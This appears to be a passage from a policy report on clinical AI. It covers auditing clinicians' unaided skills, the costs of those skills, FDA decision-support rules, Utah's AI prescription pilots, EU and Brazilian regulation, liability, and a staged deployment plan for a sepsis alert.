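### Why one doctor's results are not enough

The endoscopy curriculum recommends that hospitals monitor the adenoma detection rate (ADR), and van de Sande and his colleagues recommend separate audits of work with and without AI. Separate figures are essential because a combined rate can hide a decline in a doctor's unaided performance. Suppose a doctor's ADR was 28% before AI arrived, and is now 34% with it and 22% without it. If half of the doctor's colonoscopies use AI, the combined rate is still 28%.

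However, an audit of unaided work needs many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, it needs about 810 colonoscopies in each period, according to a slightly more exact version of the formula used for trials. On Sánchez's figures, the Polish doctors each did about 42 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before AI and 34 in the three months after. At those rates, one doctor would need almost five years to do enough for the first period and about six more years for the second.

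A hospital that ignored this problem would investigate the wrong doctors. Suppose it compares each doctor's detection rate in 40 colonoscopies before AI with the rate in 40 unaided ones after, and investigates anyone whose rate has dropped by at least six percentage points. About a quarter of doctors whose skill had not changed would show such a drop by chance, or about five in a group of 19. The audit would catch only about half of the doctors whose true rate had fallen from 28% to 22%.

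Departments should pool their doctors' results to see whether unaided detection is slipping, though even 19 doctors do barely enough colonoscopies in three months to tell. The patients may also change, as they probably did in Poland, and this can affect the detection rate. An unusually low rate for one doctor is a reason to watch that doctor work, but it isn't evidence of lost skill. Inspection time is a useful early sign because departments can measure it in every colonoscopy, whether or not the patient has an adenoma.

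Recorded cases make individual testing much more efficient. If 35% of patients have an adenoma, a doctor with a detection rate of 28% finds adenomas in 80% of the patients who have them, and a doctor with a rate of 22% finds them in 63%. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 80% to 63% takes about 105 recordings of patients with adenomas at each test, compared with 810 ordinary patients. The test also needs recordings without adenomas, so that a doctor cannot pass by reporting a polyp in every recording. If half the recordings contain an adenoma and each lasts one minute, the test takes about three and a half hours.

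Britain's breast-screening programme already does something similar through its PERFORMS scheme, in which mammogram readers regularly assess sets of difficult cases with known answers and compare their results with their colleagues'. Such tests work well for images and ECGs. They are less suitable for colonoscopy because the doctor also has to steer the camera to bring the polyp into view, a skill that can't be tested with a recording.

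### Who pays

Maintaining skills takes staff time. If 30 doctors each spend two hours a month on simulation and tests, that adds up to 720 hours a year, or about 40% of one full-time post. Mannequins, recorded cases and instructors cost extra, and so does cover for the doctors' patients while they train.

Working without AI also gives up some of the efficiency the hospital bought the AI for. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44%. If the programme went back to two radiologists without AI for one examination in ten, it would need about 8% more readings than with AI throughout, but would still keep nine-tenths of the reduction.

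Some hospitals may not save any time with AI that clinicians could use to practise without it. Bennett and colleagues report that AI can shorten heart scans, but many centres with automated tools still book appointments of 45 to 60 minutes. They also found that AI measurements need more correction, and take longer, when the images are poor. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 55% of clinicians named implementation cost as a barrier to adopting AI, so a hospital that has just paid for the software may be reluctant to pay for clinicians to practise without it.

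When deciding whether to buy an AI system, a hospital should include the cost of maintaining the skills clinicians need to work without it. If the system is worth buying only when those skills are allowed to lapse, the hospital is saving money by leaving patients unprotected during an outage. Suppliers could bear some of the cost by providing recorded cases, including their systems' known errors, and a mode that hides the AI's answer until the doctor has recorded one.

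Hospitals have less reason to pay for a year of slower, unaided practice for trainees, because trainees often move elsewhere once they qualify and their next employer gets much of the benefit. If each hospital decided for itself, there would probably be too little of this training, so whoever funds specialist training should pay for it and require it everywhere. Hospitals have a stronger incentive to run drills, because their own patients are at risk when their AI stops working.

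## What laws and professional rules allow, and the standards for safe deployment

The law mostly regulates medical software itself and leaves the skills of its users to professional bodies and employers. But the law still depends on those skills, because in the United States the lightest rules apply to software that a doctor is supposed to be able to check.

### Which tools escape FDA review

American law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption, which Congress created in 2016. Software must meet all four criteria:

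- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional without directing or replacing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

A program that lists suitable cholesterol drugs from a patient's record can meet all four criteria. One that looks for a blocked artery on a brain scan fails the first. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify either, though the FDA leaves some low-risk products alone under other policies.

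The January 2026 revision is more lenient towards software that recommends a single option instead of a list. The FDA will not enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

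Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a cut in unnecessary regulation. Covington's conclusion seems right for life-threatening decisions. In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Several of its examples compare similar programs that differ mainly in urgency.

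| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during the operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

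The FDA also classifies stroke and sepsis alarms as devices, along with software that uses a radiologist's report to indicate whether a patient with a suspected stroke should get a particular drug or go to a major stroke centre.

This boundary has two weaknesses. It depends on the maker's intended use, so a doctor can type an emergency case into a chatbot whose maker offers it only for summarising research. The fourth criterion also assumes that a professional with enough time and information will not rely too much on the software. The dermatologists who tested CORA could read the passages it cited and were not handling an emergency, but they caught only about a third of its errors. A tool can therefore qualify for the exemption because doctors are able to check its output, even if they often miss its errors in practice.

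### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

UpDoc, the insulin system, changes a patient's dose without a clinician approving each change. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. In June 2026 the company announced what it called the first FDA-cleared medical software in which LLMs deal directly with patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* notes that the public record supports a narrower claim than the one in the launch publicity.

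The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes one component that converses with the patient and a separate clinical component. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The software applies that rule to the patient's readings. Its dosing logic is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The summary does not mention an LLM. The clearance is therefore a precedent for letting software carry out a clinician's plan, but not for letting an LLM choose a dose.

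UpDoc went through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, in this case an older insulin-dosing system called d-Nav. The procedure did not require evidence that UpDoc's patients fare better. The FDA lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and relies on software testing and on studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely.

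The clearance includes a plan that lets the company make certain updates without applying again, including changes to the highest dose a clinician can set. Every update must preserve the dosing logic and pass all of the company's tests, but raising that limit could still weaken a safeguard against overdose. Clinics should check their own limits after each update.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone further than the FDA by suspending some of its own rules. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the state's licensing division to relax a rule for one company for up to 12 months, and can extend the agreement twice. The first medical agreement lets Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances. The AI cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

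The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that technically neither state nor federal law lets AI programs handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

Human review decreases as the pilot goes on. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything reaches a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works without a clinician unless its own rules require one. The original threshold was 250 prescriptions in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Counting by group is safer, because 250 correct renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence of how well the AI handles antidepressants.

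Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician did not approve, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. The AI referred the other 28% to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

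At that rate, the AI would recommend renewal in 720 of every 1,000 cases. The first physician would question about 65 of those recommendations, and neither physician would approve about 22 of them. The 97% figure favors the AI because a second physician looked only at cases the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the score. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

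The pilot has been smaller than its publicity suggests. Nonalgorithmic cites data that the radio station KUER published in October, which show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. This is hard to reconcile with a 72% renewal rate, unless many people dropped out or proved ineligible before the AI made a recommendation.

Doctronic reports no adverse events. Even if all 600 renewals had been harmless, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one in 200, by the 3/*n* rule for samples with no observed events. A physician had to authorise every request in the first phase, which was still under way after seven months, so most of the record concerns AI with human sign-off rather than autonomous AI. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious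 incidents but no robust evidence of benefit.

In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, saying it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The state kept the pilot going, set up a joint working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list. One was flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can cause fatal ones.

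In October, Utah approved three more pilots. One of them, run by Nolla Health, lets AI write first-time prescriptions, but only for eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, reviews those for the next 400 patients weekly, and then spot-checks at least 10% each month. The licensing board chose a physician to oversee the reviews.

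None of this permits AI to make emergency decisions. Utah has excluded emergency care, acute care and unstable patients from every pilot so far, and says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that rule, it would be least willing to test an AI that withdraws life support.

The federal health research agency ARPA-H is funding work on more dangerous conditions through ADVOCATE, a programme to build AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease, according to Fierce Healthcare. The programme funds development but does not itself permit anyone to use the agents. An agent that told patients to change their heart drugs would be a device under the FDA's guidance, because its advice would go to patients.

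### The European Union and Brazil

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. It also lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk. The maker must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

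The Act requires oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It does not require a clinician to approve every output, so a fully automatic defibrillator could comply. A hospital might not comply if it assigned oversight of a sepsis alert to a doctor who could no longer recognise sepsis unaided, because that doctor would lack the necessary competence.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses, including emergency triage, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Commission has also proposed that the high-risk rules should no longer apply directly to medical devices, which have their own, older regulation that already requires makers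 to show that a device is safe and performs as intended.

Brazil regulates the doctor instead. In 2026 its Federal Council of Medicine, which sets the profession's rules, issued a resolution that requires human supervision of medical AI and protects doctors who reject its advice. This protection gives doctors one less reason to follow advice that seems wrong, so it should help them catch more AI errors, but it may also lead them to reject more correct advice. Whether patients benefit depends on how good the AI is.

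### A licence for AI

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose licensing autonomous clinical AI, much as states license doctors. Wachter and Emanuel both support this even though they disagree about how much of a doctor's work AI can take over.

The argument for licensing LLMs is that the way medicine regulates doctors may suit them better than device regulation. The FDA reviews a product for a stated purpose, which suits a program that detects one disease, but an LLM that can discuss any symptom has no single purpose to test. Doctors also face problems nobody listed in advance, and medicine manages this through licensing. They pass examinations, work under supervision with gradually increasing freedom, keep to fields in which they are competent, renew their licences, and can lose them.

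The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, includes a model for overseeing AI in which the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. Officials want the board's help assessing this model and three others.

The residency is probably the most useful part to borrow. In a sepsis residency, for example, a doctor would approve each of the AI's decisions until it had handled a set number of cases well enough. The licence would then cover suspected sepsis in adults but not in newborns. The examination is less useful because an examiner can assume that a student who passes can also question a confused patient, but cannot assume this of an LLM.

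Other parts of a doctor's licence would need redesigning for an AI. Doctors change slowly, but a company can replace its model overnight, so each major update would need at least a partial re-examination. A fault in an AI can affect patients at every hospital that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. Suspending its licence would remove it from all those hospitals on the same day, perhaps leaving wards with too few staff who can do the work. Because an AI has no career or savings to lose, the company would have to bear the penalties.

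### Who is liable

In the United States, Britain and many other countries, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the harm. Courts consider AI advice as one of the facts when they apply that test.

Suppose an AI attributes a patient's chest pain to a heart attack and recommends blood thinners. The doctor gives them, and the patient dies of a torn aorta. If the doctor had measured very different blood pressures in the patient's two arms, which can indicate a tear, a competent colleague would have ordered a scan first, and relying on the AI would be a poor defence. If nothing had pointed to a tear, the doctor may not have been negligent, even though the advice was wrong.

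If a doctor overrides an AI warning of a torn aorta and the patient dies after being sent home, the override is not negligent merely because the AI was right. The family would have to show that a competent colleague would have acted on the warning and, usually, that doing so would probably have saved the patient. But the warning is in the record, so the doctor would find it hard to argue that nobody could have suspected the tear. A short note explaining the override would help the defence.

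The AI's accuracy matters in both cases. A doctor can easily defend ignoring an alert that is wrong nine times in ten, but would find it much harder to defend ignoring one that is nearly always right. As AI improves, doctors will therefore have more legal reason to accept its advice, including on the rare occasions when it is wrong. This could reduce the value of a doctor's sign-off even if doctors lose no skill.

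Not using AI could also become negligent. Courts usually judge doctors by what the profession accepts, so the legal risk of not using a tool grows once guidelines recommend it and most competent colleagues use it. Occasionally a court finds the customary practice itself negligent. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tug owners supplied them. In 1974 Washington State's highest court applied similar reasoning to eye doctors who had followed their profession's custom of not testing younger patients for glaucoma.

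Trial evidence is not yet strong enough to make this likely for most life-threatening decisions. It is more likely for software that finds blocked arteries in stroke, because treatment is urgent and a trial has shown that it starts sooner with the software. A hospital that has such software but ignores its messages faces more legal risk than one that never bought it.

Hospitals and manufacturers can be liable too. A hospital may be negligent if it installs an alert without testing it or keeps using one it knows is failing. A manufacturer may be liable for harm caused by a defective product. In the United States, the FDA's most demanding form of approval shields manufacturers from many such claims, but 510(k) clearance, which UpDoc has, generally does not. The European Union has extended its product liability rules to software, and member states must apply the new rules to products sold from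 9 December 2026.

Under Utah's pilots, patients have someone to sue if the AI harms them. Each company must carry insurance for AI-related harm or insure itself, and every prescription bears the name of a licensed physician. In the later phases, that physician may never have seen the request but is still responsible for the prescription because they set the protocol the AI follows. This is reasonable if the physician can, in practice, change the protocol or stop the system. Otherwise, naming a physician gives patients someone to sue but does not make them safer.

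### A sepsis alert, step by step

A hospital cannot tell from FDA clearance how well a product will work on its own wards, because the same product can perform very differently at different hospitals, as the Epic sepsis model did. A hypothetical hospital admits 2,500 patients a month, 100 of whom have sepsis, and wants to install an AI alert.

The hospital starts with local validation by running the software on its own past records. Reviewers who cannot see the alert's scores decide which patients had sepsis and when staff first suspected it. An alarm counts as a success only if it came before staff suspected sepsis or soon enough afterward to matter. The hospital also sets the pass mark in advance, for example that the alert must catch at least 55% of cases and that at least one in five alarms must be correct.

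Suppose that in four months of records, with 400 cases of sepsis, the alert raises 1,200 alarms and catches 240 cases. Its sensitivity is 60% (95% confidence interval about 55% to 65%), and 20% of its alarms are correct, so it just passes. The hospital should also check groups of patients separately. If only 60 of the 400 were cancer patients, the interval for them would be about 48% to 72% at the same sensitivity, and the hospital would need years of records to know whether the alert works for them.

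The next step is a silent trial, in which the alert runs on live data but nobody acts on it. This exposes delays that past records can hide, such as a blood result timed at 2 p.m. that may not have reached the computer until 4 p.m. It also keeps the alert from influencing the diagnoses used to judge it. Analysts should see the scores only after patients have gone home. Otherwise, they would have to choose between spoiling the trial and leaving someone untreated.

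Over two months the alert might raise 600 alarms and catch 120 of 200 cases. If staff had already begun treating 80 of those patients, the alert could have helped the other 40, or one for every 15 alarms. At ten minutes per alarm, that is two and a half hours of staff time for each patient it might help. For a disease that kills more than one patient in ten, this seems worthwhile if the hospital has enough staff.

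The hospital then releases the alert in stages, starting with a few wards and adding the rest in random order, as the Houston stroke centres did with their software. A nurse examines each flagged patient and a doctor decides on antibiotics. The hospital tracks deaths, the time to the first dose, and how many people without an infection receive antibiotics.

Records of overrides then show whether the doctor's approval is worth keeping. Suppose the alert raises 300 alarms a month, 240 of them false, and doctors reject 225 false alarms and five true ones. Nearly all of the overrides are right, so sign-off clearly reduces errors, but its effect on deaths is less clear. If each wrongly rejected alarm adds five percentage points to a patient's risk of death, the five rejections cause 0.25 deaths a month. If each unnecessary course of antibiotics adds 0.1 percentage points, the 225 correct rejections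 prevent about 0.23. The hospital would need real figures for both risks, and would have to consider antibiotic resistance, before letting nurses give the first dose without a doctor's approval.

Once the alert is on every ward, the hospital needs a threshold for suspending it. Suppose a typical month has 100 cases and the alert catches about 60 of them. The hospital might decide to suspend the alert if it catches fewer than 50 in a month. Chance alone would trigger that rule about once in five years. If sensitivity had fallen to 45%, the chance of triggering the rule in the first month would be about four in five, but if it had fallen only to 50%, the chance would be less than half. Daily checks on the inputs, such as the share of records with a blood count, can reveal some faults much sooner.

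To count the missed cases, staff have to check for sepsis in patients who triggered no alarm. Someone on duty must also have the authority to suspend the alert at any hour without committee approval. The software should then go back to running silently, without alerting staff, so that engineers can study the fault.

The fallback has to be ready before the first ward starts using the AI. Nurses could score patients by hand at set times, or the hospital could keep a simple rule-based alert on a separate system. The large Saudi trial reported fewer deaths with an alert of that kind, which suggests that the second option could be a good one. Either way, staff need to be able to recognise sepsis unaided, and they need drills to show that they can do so fast enough.

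The last step is incident reporting. The hospital should review every death from sepsis in which no alarm sounded, not just the cases that staff report. The review should record which version of the software was running, what data it received, what score it gave and what staff did. The software's maker needs this information too, because the same fault may be affecting other hospitals.

### Which steps the law requires

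Most of these steps are voluntary for hospitals. The table leaves out the duties of the maker, except where only the maker has one.

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Recommended | Recommended; under the AI Act, hospitals will have to ensure that input data they control suit the system's purpose |
| Silent trial | Recommended | Recommended |
| Staged release | Recommended; Utah requires it in its prescribing pilots | Recommended |
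| Monitoring, with a threshold for stopping | Recommended | The AI Act will require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems and suspend them if they present a risk, but sets no numerical threshold |
| Fallback | No rule specific to AI | No rule specific to AI for hospitals |
| Incident reporting | Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to | Makers must report serious incidents |

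If a medical device may have contributed to a patient's death, American hospitals have ten working days to report the death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. This duty covers software only if it counts as a device, and it has little effect if nobody connects the death with the software.

Utah makes more of the steps compulsory. Companies that use AI to prescribe there must start under full human review, meet an agreed benchmark before that review is relaxed, and report every month. The state can end an agreement at any time. These rules apply to a company that renews blood pressure tablets, while an American hospital can switch on a cleared sepsis alert in every ward on the day it arrives.
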